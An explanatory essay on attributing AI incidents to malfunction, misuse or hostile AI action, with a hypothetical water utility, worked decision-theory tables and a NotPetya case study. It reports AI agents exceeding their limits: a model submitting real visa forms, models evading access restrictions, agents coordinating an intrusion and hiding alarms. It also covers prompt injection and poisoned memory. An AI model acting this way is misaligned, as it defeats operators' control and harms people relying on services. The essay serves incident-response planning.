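# Deciding during a crisis whether an AI incident is an accident, human misuse or hostile action by the AI itself

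## The three possible causes and why the response depends on them

When an AI system causes serious harm, or appears to, responders seldom know the cause at once. The system may have malfunctioned, a person may have used it against its owners or someone else, or the system may have knowingly violated its operators' limits without anyone telling it to. All three are AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm to people, systems or institutions. Finding out who or what caused an incident, and then what they intended, is called attribution, a term also used in cyberattack investigations. Attribution can take weeks, but responders may have only an hour to act, and a measure that suits one cause can make matters worse if the cause is another.

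In a hypothetical case, a water utility runs its pumps with AI agents, which are AI models set up to pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. At two in the morning, the agents begin lowering the pressure at several pumping stations, although no operator told them to. Their credentials are valid, and the control software allows every command. The duty officer estimates that a hospital at the edge of the network will lose its water in about an hour. Last night's update may have mixed up two units of pressure. Somebody may have hidden an instruction in a maintenance ticket, which the agents took for an order. Or the agents, which the utility scores on energy use, may have found that low pressure saves electricity and may now be suppressing the alarm that should stop them.

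The officer could cut the agents off and send crews to run the pumps by hand, which might save the hospital's supply. The officer would still have to decide whether to restart the agents, whether to call the vendor or the police, and whether to believe the agents' status reports about the night.

### Who acted, and what they intended

An AI incident may be a malfunction, misuse or adversarial AI behaviour. A malfunction is harm that no person or AI system intended, caused by a fault, a wrong setting or a misunderstood instruction. Misuse is harm that a person, group or state causes on purpose by using or hijacking an AI system. Adversarial AI behaviour is an AI system knowingly acting against the limits or interests of the people responsible for it, without a human directing it to. A system acts knowingly if it had registered the limit and went round it anyway, whether or not it has any malice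 or inner life.

Asking what caused an incident means asking both who or what acted and what they intended. At the utility, the agents changed the settings under all three explanations, and the control logs may confirm this within minutes. The remaining dispute is about what was intended and by whom. Even the actor's identity is less certain than it seems, because an intruder who had stolen the agents' credentials could leave much the same log entries.

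Some incidents fit more than one definition. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction where an agent will read it, such as on a web page or in an email. The agent does the damage, but the attacker intended it, so the case is misuse. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency (CISA), makes the same distinction. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. An agent following a planted instruction counts as instructed, and so does a model in which somebody has deliberately built a backdoor. Still, a prompt injection works only because the agent fails to distinguish data from instructions,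 so different people are needed to find the attacker and to fix the defect.

An agent that pursues its assigned goal by forbidden means is harder to classify. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form on the State Department's live website instead. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications this way, in May and August, and processed none of them. This was a malfunction if the model mistook the live site for another practice copy, but mild adversarial AI behaviour if it recognised that the site was real and off limits.

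A simple mistake explains other cases less well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also lists models that worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and models that used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their own web tool. Anthropic rated the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. More serious cases include the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents coordinated the intrusion over several days on an unsanctioned message board.

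### What responders do for each cause

In all three cases, the first aim is containment, which means stopping the incident from spreading before its cause is removed or known. After that, the usual responses differ.

| Decision | Malfunction | Misuse | Adversarial AI behaviour | Why the wrong response does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to stop | The faulty agent or setting, until engineers can restart it safely | The attacker's access: accounts, stolen credentials, the channel carrying planted instructions | Every copy of the model with similar access, and any credentials it could have taken | A quick restart hands control back to an attacker or to the agent; a wide shutdown over a wrong setting cuts services that people need |
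| Whom to tell | The vendor, the safety regulator, other users of the product | Police, the national cyber agency, owners of hijacked accounts | The model's developer, the government, others who run the model | Other operators keep running a dangerous system while police look for an attacker who does not exist |
| Who leads | Engineers who know the plant | Security staff, then police or intelligence services | Security staff with the developer's AI specialists, and outsiders to check the developer's account | Engineers who repair first may wipe the traces of a crime; investigators who seal a broken system delay its repair |
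| Whether secrecy helps | Rarely; openness spreads the fix | Often, for a short time, while defenders map the intruder's access | Yes towards the AI system, no towards others who run it | Openness warns an attacker; secrecy about a fault leaves others exposed to it |
| Whether to trust logs and AI tools | Mostly, after a check that the fault spared them | Only those beyond the attacker's reach | Only logs the agent could not alter; not the same model's account of itself | False records clear the culprit; distrust of sound ones throws away the fastest route to the fault |
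| Whether rivals are opponents or partners | Partners, who may run the same software | Possible opponents, if a state or competitor is behind it | Probable partners, who face the same danger | An accusation loses a partner's help and invites retaliation; sharing defensive plans with the attacker helps the attack |

The most developed argument for matching the response to the cause concerns what to stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides loss of control over AI into accidental and adversarial kinds and proposes a different style of containment for each. Accidents call for circuit breakers like the automatic halts on stock exchanges, which trip by themselves, disconnect systems that are driving one another out of bounds, and reset quickly. Against an adversary, the paper proposes escalating measures that officials authorise one at a time and keep in force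 until they have verified that the threat is gone. An adversary adapts and might, for instance, leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices, in which case a reset would restore the conditions from which the incident began. Treating an accident as hostile is also harmful, because a utility that waits for proof that no hostile agent remains could wait a long time if there never was one.

This is persuasive, but Gruetzemacher writes about catastrophes, leaves deliberate human misuse out of the two-way split, and treats detection and verification as beyond the paper's scope. The duty officer can therefore look up what to do in each column of the table, but not how to find out which column applies. Responders also can't always switch the system off. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, responders in critical infrastructure need to quarantine systems and preserve evidence,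 but they also need a way to keep the service running manually or in a reduced form, and they have to treat an AI system's tool permissions and decision authority as part of the incident.

The three causes call for different responses, most of all on secrecy. In a joint advisory that Security Magazine summarises, government cybersecurity agencies warn responders against fixing affected systems too early, since an intruder who notices can change tactics. Blocking the intruder's infrastructure at once stops the defenders from seeing what the intruder is doing, and an early password reset achieves little against someone who probably holds several sets of credentials. So a security team may have good reason to watch for a while before acting. With a malfunction there is nobody to tip off, and the pressure keeps falling while the team watches. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026),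 a presentation from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, lists "surveillance vs. interdiction" among nine topics that an organisation's AI incident policy should settle in advance.

According to TechTarget, the same advisory says it is a mistake to communicate over the affected network. That advice applies more widely if the AI itself is hostile. If the utility's agents can read the staff chat, it is the wrong place to plan their shutdown, and an AI assistant built on the same model is a questionable choice for analysing the logs.

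### Two schemes for sorting incidents

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for a NIST workshop in May, proposes two categories of AI incident. In "AI under attack", somebody compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, for example by prompt injection, stealing the model or poisoning its training data. In "misuse or malfunction", the AI's development, use or failure causes harm without such a compromise. NIST planned separate guidance for each category.

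The division makes sense for an institute deciding which manuals to write. Nelson (2026) points out in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that the institute's existing incident-response guide is for cybersecurity incidents. Attacks on AI fit there with some updating. For the duty officer, the second category is close to useless because it groups a state that runs hacking operations through an AI provider's accounts with a chatbot that makes things up. Those are the two causes the officer most needs to tell apart. The category also doesn't separate out adversarial AI behaviour. Raunak and Cihon list "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its set measure without doing what its designers wanted, as a malfunction, regardless of what the system had registered about the rules.

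Official wording has since changed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin announcing the workshop's report, refers to "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's term). The term "control incident", which NIST, NSA and CISA defined in October, is closer to adversarial AI behaviour than anything in the May slides, but it is broader. "Uninstructed" means only that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the term covers both an agent that misread the scope of its task and one that understood the scope and went beyond it anyway. Nobody can apply the term with confidence before ruling out an attacker, which is a large part of the officer's task.

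*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses finer categories. It derives six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from press reports. Three are intentional: harm by design, where the developer built the system to do harm; misuse, where the user does harm with it against the developer's wishes; and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures; failures of the humans who should have overseen the system; and "integration harm", where a system works as intended in a setting that does not suit it. This classification rightly separates misuse from failure, but it attributes intention only to people, whether developers, users or attackers. An AI agent that knowingly broke its limits would have to be classed as an AI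 failure, in the same category as a faulty face-recognition match.

Both schemes suit incidents whose facts are already known, though even those facts can be too thin to identify the cause. When Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 incidents, 48 could have been either misuse or harm by design, because outsiders could not tell what AI system was behind the harm. Hoffmann also treats intentionality as a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and assumes that harm in borderline cases was unintentional unless evidence suggests otherwise. In a database, the worst result of that rule is a misfiled entry. A duty officer who follows it risks a missed attack, in which responders treat a deliberate act as a fault or a lesser crime. Assuming the worst risks a false alarm, in which they treat a fault or minor intrusion as a major attack.

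### Why the early evidence is thin

Past frequencies are one kind of evidence about the cause, and they favour malfunction. AI failures accounted for 89 of Hoffmann's 200 incidents, more than any other mechanism. Brennen cites 169 publicly reported incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker. The two counts agree less than they seem to, because the 48 cases Hoffmann could not classify were deliberate under either possible classification, so at least 24% of that sample was deliberate. The counts also use different definitions and cover different periods. Both provide little evidence about agents that control pumps, which hardly existed when most of these incidents happened.

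The evidence available during an incident does not distinguish the three causes well. A unit error, an instruction planted by an attacker and deliberate evasion by the AI can all produce the same valid commands from the same authorised account. Gruetzemacher describes AI systems so deeply embedded and tightly coupled that their interactions resemble adversarial action, even though no system has an adversarial strategy. A competent attacker would also want an attack to look like a bug. The transcript, which records an agent's actions and, where kept, its written reasoning, might distinguish the cases, but reading it properly takes time.

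Often the victim does not have the transcript, because the AI belongs to someone else. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, the company detected it in late September and the police heard in early October. Until then, the police had the tip without the transcript that explained it. They complained about the delay, with some reason, but even a faster company would have had to notice one web form among everything its models did that month. A utility that rents its agents from a vendor has a similar problem if an incident happens at two in the morning, because it depends on whoever answers the vendor's phone. NIST lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters it still has to clarify.

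Gruetzemacher thinks some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, while Brennen warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it, setting out what to do with the system during those weeks.

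## Choosing a response when the cause is uncertain: the decision theory

A containment plan has to specify a response before anyone knows the cause of the incident. Decision theory, the study of choosing among actions whose results are uncertain, has a standard method for this. Planners list the possible causes and give each a probability. They then list the available responses and estimate the loss, or how bad the result would be, for each pair of response and cause. A response's expected loss is the sum of its losses, each multiplied by the probability of the corresponding cause. Planners using this method choose the response with the lowest expected loss.

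Doctors do something like this by instinct. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that they may treat a patient for malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. The probability at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating is called the therapeutic threshold. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* (Boyles, Lynen and colleagues, 2020) cites the one attempt to measure it for that disease, which kills almost everyone who goes untreated. For a very stable patient, doctors wanted a probability of at least 51.4% before starting treatment without further tests. For a very unstable patient, the threshold was about zero because waiting was more dangerous, even though the doctors were no more confident of the diagnosis.

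### A worked example

Suppose that crews at the water utility have secured the hospital's supply by hand, which is worth doing whatever the cause. The agents are still running the rest of the network, and the duty officer has three options:

- **Repair and restart:** engineers correct the pressure setting and hand full control back to the agents.
- **Security response:** staff revoke accounts and credentials, close the channels through which outside instructions could arrive, preserve the evidence, and leave the agents working under supervision.
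- **Full isolation:** staff shut down every copy of the agents, disconnect the control network and run all the pumps by hand until they know that reconnecting is safe.

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. One unit of loss is the cost of a routine repair to a system that had only a fault.

| | Malfunction | Misuse | Adversarial AI behaviour | Expected loss at first | Expected loss after altered logs |
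|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at first | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
| Probability after altered logs | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.29 | | |
| Loss: repair and restart | 1 | 20 | 100 | 14.7 | 40.5 |
| Loss: security response | 5 | 4 | 40 | 8.3 | 14.5 |
| Loss: full isolation | 15 | 10 | 10 | 13.5 | 10.7 |

At first, the expected loss of repairing and restarting is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 100, or 14.7. Nearly all of that comes from the two less likely causes. The expected loss is 8.3 for the security response and 13.5 for full isolation. The officer should therefore choose the security response, even though a malfunction is more than twice as likely as the other two causes combined.

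Now suppose an engineer discovers that the control logs have gaps and rewritten entries. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each cause using its likelihood, which is the probability of finding altered logs if that cause were true. Suppose the likelihood is 0.02 for a malfunction, since faults do sometimes corrupt logs, and 0.3 for both misuse and adversarial AI behaviour. Multiplying each cause's old probability by its likelihood gives 0.014, 0.06 and 0.03. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.104, makes the probabilities add up to one again. Malfunction falls to about 0.13, while misuse rises to about 0.58 and adversarial AI behaviour to about 0.29.

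Full isolation now has a lower expected loss than the security response, 10.7 against 14.5, even though misuse is the most likely cause and the security response is the best one for misuse. This is because the security response would lead to a loss of 40 if the agents turned out to be hostile, and the probability of that is now more than one in four. The loss from isolation is never more than 15.

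In both rounds, the best response was the one suited to a less likely cause, so choosing the least harmful response is a different task from identifying the most likely cause. The logs helped more with choosing a response than with identifying the cause. Misuse is still exactly twice as likely as adversarial AI behaviour, because altered logs are equally likely under both. The alterations are evidence that something was hidden, but they don't help to identify who hid it.

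### The same choice in a simulated oilfield

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, tested several decision rules on a similar problem. They simulated a group of four oil wells with 15 instruments, whose readings could go wrong through wear, weather or an attacker's false data. A program compared the readings with a physical model's predictions, raised an alarm if they diverged, and gave a probability for each cause. The losses they assigned, also illustrative, were 50 for treating an attack as wear and 8 for sending a worn sensor to the security team.

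Acting on the most likely cause produced an average loss of 8.80 units per episode, compared with 4.28 for sending every alarm to the security team without attribution. The program noticed attacks quickly but correctly identified only 42% of them at the moment of the alarm, and acting on the most likely cause treated the other 58% as harmless. Minimising expected loss gave an average loss of 3.74, but the difference from escalating everything was within the margin of error.

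Those averages give normal operation, wear, weather and attack equal weight, which makes attacks far more common than an operator would expect. When Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that only 2% of episodes were attacks, acting on the most likely cause led to a lower average loss (1.34) than escalating every alarm (1.59), and minimising expected loss led to the lowest (0.95). So "assume the worst" is no safer as a general rule than "go with the most likely cause", and which of them does more damage depends on how common attacks are. These results come from a simulator, not field data, but they show that the worked example's conclusion doesn't depend only on the numbers chosen for it.

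### How long it is worth waiting

If the officer knew the cause, the loss would be 1 for a malfunction, 4 for misuse and 10 for adversarial AI behaviour. Under the first set of probabilities, the expected loss would then be 2.5. Without that knowledge, the best choice has an expected loss of 8.3. The difference, 5.8, is the expected value of perfect information. Before the logs are found, no investigation can be worth more than this.

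It also limits how long the officer can usefully wait. If the damage grows by one unit an hour in the meantime, waiting is worthwhile for at most 5.8 hours, and only if the investigation then settles the matter completely. At ten units an hour, the limit is 35 minutes.

Real investigations seldom settle the matter completely, so they are worth less. Suppose the officer can delay the decision to have the logs checked. On the likelihoods above, the check has about a 10% chance of finding alterations, in which case the officer would isolate the system and save 3.8 units compared with the security response. Otherwise the logs look clean and the security response remains the best choice, so the check saves nothing. On average the check is worth 0.4 units, or 24 minutes of delay at one unit an hour. Boyles and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a test is useful for deciding on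 treatment only if its result could change the decision. Many of the things investigators want to know during a crisis could not change the response.

Even perfect information can lose almost all its value if it comes late. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* models British outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease, in which officials must choose a culling policy before they know how the infection spreads. In one version of the model, knowing this from the start was worth £45.9 million. Learning it a month into the epidemic was worth only £0.78 million, or 1.7% as much.

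Acting early can also be a mistake, particularly if the action is expensive and hard to reverse. *Control fast or control smart*, also about outbreaks, describes models that put a value on keeping the option to act later. Aljumaily and colleagues also found that waiting can help. Six hours after the alarm, their program identified 73% of attacks correctly, up from 42%, and deciding then instead of immediately cut the average cost from 3.18 to 2.56 under a rule that let an analyst review unclear cases. However, these figures assigned no cost to the wait itself. They calculated that waiting is no longer worthwhile if an attack in progress does more than about 0.23 to 0.50 units of damage an hour, which is less than 1% of the cost of missing the attack altogether. An attack on a water supply could easily exceed that rate.

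The officer can also start the security response now and investigate while it runs, an option these calculations leave out. If the officer can move to full isolation later without much extra loss, there is little reason to wait. The officer can then use the value of information to decide how much effort to put into the investigation, rather than how long to wait before responding.

### What if the numbers are guesses?

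These numbers are guesses, and some affect the decision more than others. Suppose the officer has no idea how likely adversarial AI behaviour is, but still thinks the odds of malfunction to misuse are seven to two. The security response has the lowest expected loss for any probability of adversarial AI behaviour from zero up to about 23%. Two colleagues who put that probability at 1% and 20% should therefore choose the same response, and they don't need to settle their disagreement first.

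The best choice is more sensitive to the losses, so an operator's preparations can change it as much as the evidence does. If the utility had practised running its pumps by hand, so that isolating the system over a mere fault meant a loss of 7 units instead of 15, isolation would have been the best choice from the start, with an expected loss of 7.9 units against 8.3.

The largest losses are the hardest to estimate. The table puts the loss from a security response to a hostile agent at 40. Somebody who fears that the agent could spread well beyond the utility might put it at 4,000, and isolation would then be the better choice whenever the probability of adversarial AI behaviour exceeded about one in 440. Nobody can tell one in 440 from one in 4,400 on the evidence of a single night. In such a case, the method shows that the two sides disagree about how bad the worst outcome would be, but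 neither the method nor more log analysis can settle that.

Past cases also can't supply a reliable probability for the rarest cause. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules, but warns that the collection can't show how often such behaviour occurs, because it includes only departures that somebody noticed and disclosed. The paper also describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave internet access to agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models, and the agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That rate applies only to those tests. The officer needs to know how often misbehaviour is the cause when a pump loses pressure, which depends just as much on how often pumps lose pressure for other reasons.

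The same difficulty arises with tuberculous meningitis, a far better documented problem with more than 100,000 new cases a year. Boyles and colleagues count at least 12 published models for estimating its probability from symptoms and basic tests. Most did well on the patients used to develop them, but their performance varied in new populations. In an extreme case, Aljumaily and colleagues' program labelled every alarm an attack when they moved it to a new simulated site without adjusting it. Refitting the physical model to 60 episodes of normal operation there fixed this. A water utility can collect plenty of data on normal operation, but hardly any on hostile agents.

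One option is to ignore the probabilities and choose the response whose worst case is least bad. In the table that is always isolation, with a worst case of 15, compared with 40 and 100 for the other responses. But a utility that followed this rule would shut down its control system at every unexplained drop in pressure, even when the evidence showed that the cause was probably a fault.

One compromise is the restricted Bayes/Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of the expected result and the best and worst cases. The weight depends on how confident the decision-maker is in the probabilities. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) uses this rule to model an attacker who knows nothing about the defender's configuration. Applied to the officer's first choice, with all the remaining weight on the worst case, the rule favours the security response if confidence is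 above about 83% and isolation if it is lower. This is a reasonable way to be cautious, although somebody still has to make up the confidence level.

I would still prefer the table to an unaided hunch.

A hunch depends on the same guesses about probabilities and losses, but nobody else can inspect them or point out which one determines the choice.

### Evidence that an opponent can plant

Bayes' rule takes the likelihoods as given, but an opponent can change them. An opponent who expects investigators to check the logs can leave the logs clean or plant misleading evidence, as the NotPetya attackers did in 2017 when they disguised sabotage as ransomware.

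Hiding is the simpler tactic. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the physical model and kept the false readings consistent with it. Their program raised an alarm in 45% of these attacks and attributed only 2% to an attacker. Finding no sign of an attack is therefore weak evidence that no capable opponent is involved. In the utility example, finding nothing wrong with the logs raises the probability of a malfunction only from 0.70 to 0.77, and even this small rise assumes that three in ten opponents would have left traces.

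An attacker could also frame the AI. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which poisoned material in agents' shared memory was mistaken for misalignment in the model itself, and warns that such errors can misdirect the response. Suppose the officer finds a note in the agents' memory that sets out a plan to suppress the pressure alarm. Say the chance of finding such a note is 20% if the agents are hostile and 0.1% otherwise. Starting from the original probabilities, the note makes adversarial AI behaviour 96% likely. If one human attacker in ten would plant such a note, that probability drops to 49%, and the probability of misuse is also 49%.

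The attribution no longer holds, but isolation is still the better response, with an expected loss of about 10 against about 22 for the security response. An officer who relied on a forged note would have been right to isolate the system but badly wrong to announce that the AI had turned on its operators.

### Attribution as a process

Somebody has to supply the probabilities and likelihoods. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how investigators of network intrusions reach their judgements, and divides the work into three levels. At the technical level, investigators ask how the intruder got in, what code ran and which machines it touched. At the operational level, they combine the technical findings with other information to develop competing explanations of what kind of operation it was. At the strategic level, senior analysts and leaders ask who was responsible,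 why they did it and what response it deserves.

Investigators move back and forth between the levels. A political tip-off may send technicians back to look for something they had missed, and a new technical detail may disprove a favoured explanation. But uncertainty tends to grow towards the strategic level. Investigators can often establish from traces on a machine how an intruder got in, but they have to infer the motive. Rid and Buchanan give the example of a cyberattack that causes a minor power cut, which could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident by an intruder who was only looking around.

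In this scheme, the technical questions at the utility are which account sent the commands and whether anyone altered the logs. The operational questions include whether the pattern required inside knowledge of the network and whether other utilities have seen it. The strategic questions include whether the agents recognised the limit they crossed and whether a person wanted them to cross it. Many of the clues that Rid and Buchanan describe, such as working hours, language settings and reused servers, help to identify the people and organisations behind an attack, but are of little use for telling a confused agent from a hostile one.

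Better answers usually require more sources and more time. In 1998, American investigators discovered a large set of intrusions into government and university networks, later known as Moonlight Maze. The evidence on the computers was not enough to identify the culprit. Military analysts could attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after they added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan warn that in a serious case, political events may move faster than this kind of investigation.

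Rid and Buchanan are also suspicious of calculation. They argue that no technical routine can quantify or fully automate attribution, and that formal models can conceal a lack of insight. This is a fair warning against treating the figure of 0.58 in the worked example as a finding about the world, but it is a weaker objection to using such figures to choose a response. Rid and Buchanan say that governments decide when attribution is good enough for action, and a loss table helps with that decision because "good enough" varies with the action. A 30% chance that agents are hostile may be ample reason to disconnect them, but the same chance that a foreign state is behind an attack is far too low to justify retaliation.

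*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that better attribution can sometimes encourage attacks. In its model, several potential attackers weigh the gain from an attack against the risk of retaliation, and a defender sees only an unreliable signal of whether an attack occurred and who was behind it. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can correctly identify who carried out the newly detected ones. Detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken deterrence, because suspicion falls on several potential attackers and the defender becomes reluctant to retaliate against any of them. Improving a signal that was already strong enough to trigger retaliation can also weaken deterrence. Suppose American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean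 hackers use. An attack from a North Korean server without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates less often in such cases, and North Korea has more reason to attack. In the paper's numerical example, the probability of an attack rises from one in four to one in three. The effect depends on attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's attribution is and adjusting to it in advance. It therefore gives the duty officer no reason to avoid learning more about an incident already under way, and it doesn't apply to malfunctions, which the threat of retaliation cannot deter.

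## NotPetya and other attacks first taken for something else

NotPetya is the best-documented case of responders misreading a large attack. On 27 June 2017 this malicious program spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Most victims took it for ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can sell the owner the key. It was a wiper, a program that permanently destroys data, and Western governments later concluded that Russian military intelligence had released it. It counts as a missed attack, even though responders noticed it at once, because they mistook state sabotage for a lesser crime.

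### The first two days

NotPetya restarted victims' computers and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. *The MeDoc Connection*, an account by Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, begins on the morning of the outbreak with a message from partners in Ukraine, who reported a massive ransomware attack and asked for help.

Ransomware was a sensible first guess. The attackers had reused code from Petya, a genuine ransomware program from 2016. WannaCry, which also demanded a ransom, had spread worldwide in May using the same stolen hacking tool. Some reports said the new program arrived by email, as people had said of WannaCry. Talos thinks these reports arose because some of the first infected machines also happened to carry Lokibot, an unrelated program that did seem to have come by email.

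Talos had a reason for suspicion independent of the code, because earlier in 2017 it had helped Ukrainian organisations against an attacker who tried to deploy a wiper and switched to ransomware when security software blocked it.

Researchers quickly corrected the mistake. On 28 June, SiliconANGLE's *Petya attack wasn’t actually ransomware. It was something far worse* (2017) reported that several of them had independently concluded that the program was not ransomware. One of them, Matt Suiche of the security company Comae, compared it with its 2016 predecessor in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* (2017). The 2016 program encoded the first sectors of the disk reversibly, so that a victim who paid could get them back, but the new one overwrote 18 sectors without saving them anywhere.

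Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, made a better argument in Securelist's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware*. In the older programs, the "installation ID" on the victim's screen contained the information needed to recover the decryption key. The victim sent the ID to the criminals, who used their own private key to extract the decryption key from it. NotPetya filled that field with random characters, so the attackers could not extract a key from it.

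The overwritten sectors were weaker evidence than Suiche's headline suggested. SecurityWeek reported another researcher's point that those sectors are empty on any standard Windows installation, and Suiche had acknowledged that they mattered only on some machines. But the conclusion didn't depend on them. The US government's alert, CISA's *TA17-181A*, judged from the encryption methods that victims probably could not have recovered their files even if the attackers had received the ID.

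A careless criminal can write ransomware that fails to decrypt, so irreversible damage doesn't prove that anyone intended it to be irreversible. According to Threatpost, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of Kaspersky told a webinar that week that this was a wiper attack, but he left it to others to speculate about whether that was intentional. Suiche went further and suggested that a state had used the ransom note as a lure to make the press write about mysterious hackers. This was still a guess on 28 June, though it turned out to be right.

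### From a tax program to the world's ports

The route into the victims' networks provided much better evidence of intent. The malware came in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (WeLiveSecurity, 2017), from the security company ESET, reports that at least three M.E.Doc updates, from 14 April, 15 May and 22 June, contained a hidden way in. ESET thought it very unlikely that anybody could have built this without access to the program's source code.

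Talos's colleagues reached the software's maker on the evening of 29 June and examined its server logs. Somebody had stolen an administrator's password. On the morning of the attack, the intruder changed the update server's settings to send requests from customers' computers to a machine under the intruder's control. The logs first record this redirection at 9:11:59 UTC and last record it at 12:31:12. Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside that period. The intruder then restored the original settings, and somebody wiped the other machine the same evening.

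The NotPetya attackers could run any code at most Ukrainian businesses and at the foreign companies that traded there. To a criminal, that access was worth far more than a stream of $300 payments, but the attackers gave it up in one morning. Talos concluded with high confidence that their aim was destruction rather than money. Giving up the access is stronger evidence of their aim than a ransom note, which anybody can write, because few attackers would spend months building such access and then throw it away for a disguise.

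Once inside a company, the program spread by itself. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), describes the two tools it used. EternalBlue, which hackers had stolen from the NSA, exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already patched. Mimikatz collected passwords from a computer's memory, which let the program log in to other machines on the network, including patched ones. A company that had patched nearly all its computers could therefore still lose them.

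At the American drug company Merck, the program infected 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Merck Cyberattack Damages Don't Fall Within Policy Exclusion for 'Hostile/Warlike Action'* (2023). The total passed 40,000. At the Danish shipping company Maersk, the infection started in one Odessa office that used M.E.Doc for its tax returns.

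### Who sent it, and whom they meant to hit

Analysts needed about a day to establish that NotPetya destroyed data. Public attribution took much longer outside Ukraine, whose authorities blamed Russia within days. On 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack, the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* attributed it to the Russian military. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. The White House made the same attribution within hours.

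Some of that delay was in making the attribution public. The Washington Post reported in January 2018 that the CIA had reached the same conclusion, with high confidence, in November 2017. So the 233 days are an upper limit on how long attribution took, and a poor guide to how soon a well-informed government could have acted on it.

The Russian embassy in London replied that the accusation was "not backed by any evidence", as TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018) reported. This was a fair description of the British press release, which stated a judgement but not the grounds for it. More detail came on 15 October 2020, when an American grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) lists four of them as developers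 of parts of NotPetya. No court has tried the officers, so the charges remain accusations.

It is still unclear whether the attackers meant to hurt companies outside Ukraine. The British statement calls Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors the primary targets and attributes the wider spread to an "indiscriminate design". Talos thought the targets included any organisation that chose to do business with Ukraine. Steinberg and colleagues similarly describe the attack as a warning to foreign firms.

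There is evidence both that the harm to foreign companies was accidental and that it was deliberate. ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The program also reached Rosneft and Gazprom, two Russian state-controlled energy companies, which suggests that it was not carefully aimed. However, the hidden code in M.E.Doc collected the official registration number of every organisation that used it, so the attackers could have looked up whose Ukrainian offices they were in. They still released a self-spreading program into all of them. That supports indifference to foreign victims better than it supports either an accident or a plan to hit Maersk. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* described the attack as "reckless", which falls in the middle of the range of intentions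 that Hoffmann describes.

A government considering sanctions can take months to settle these questions, but the people running Merck's and Maersk's networks had minutes. The United States waited before promising "international consequences" in its statement, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on the GRU in March 2018. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018) noted that the other governments made no such promise in their statements.

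### What the wrong reading cost

Some victims paid the ransom. Kaspersky's founder publicly warned on 28 June that payment would not help, according to IBTimes India. The attackers' bitcoin wallet had collected about $10,000 when they emptied it a week after the attack, a tiny sum compared with the damage.

The German company that hosted the attackers' email address closed it on the first day. This did no harm only because NotPetya was not the ordinary ransomware it was mistaken for. If it had been, the closure would have cut victims off from the only people who could sell them the key.

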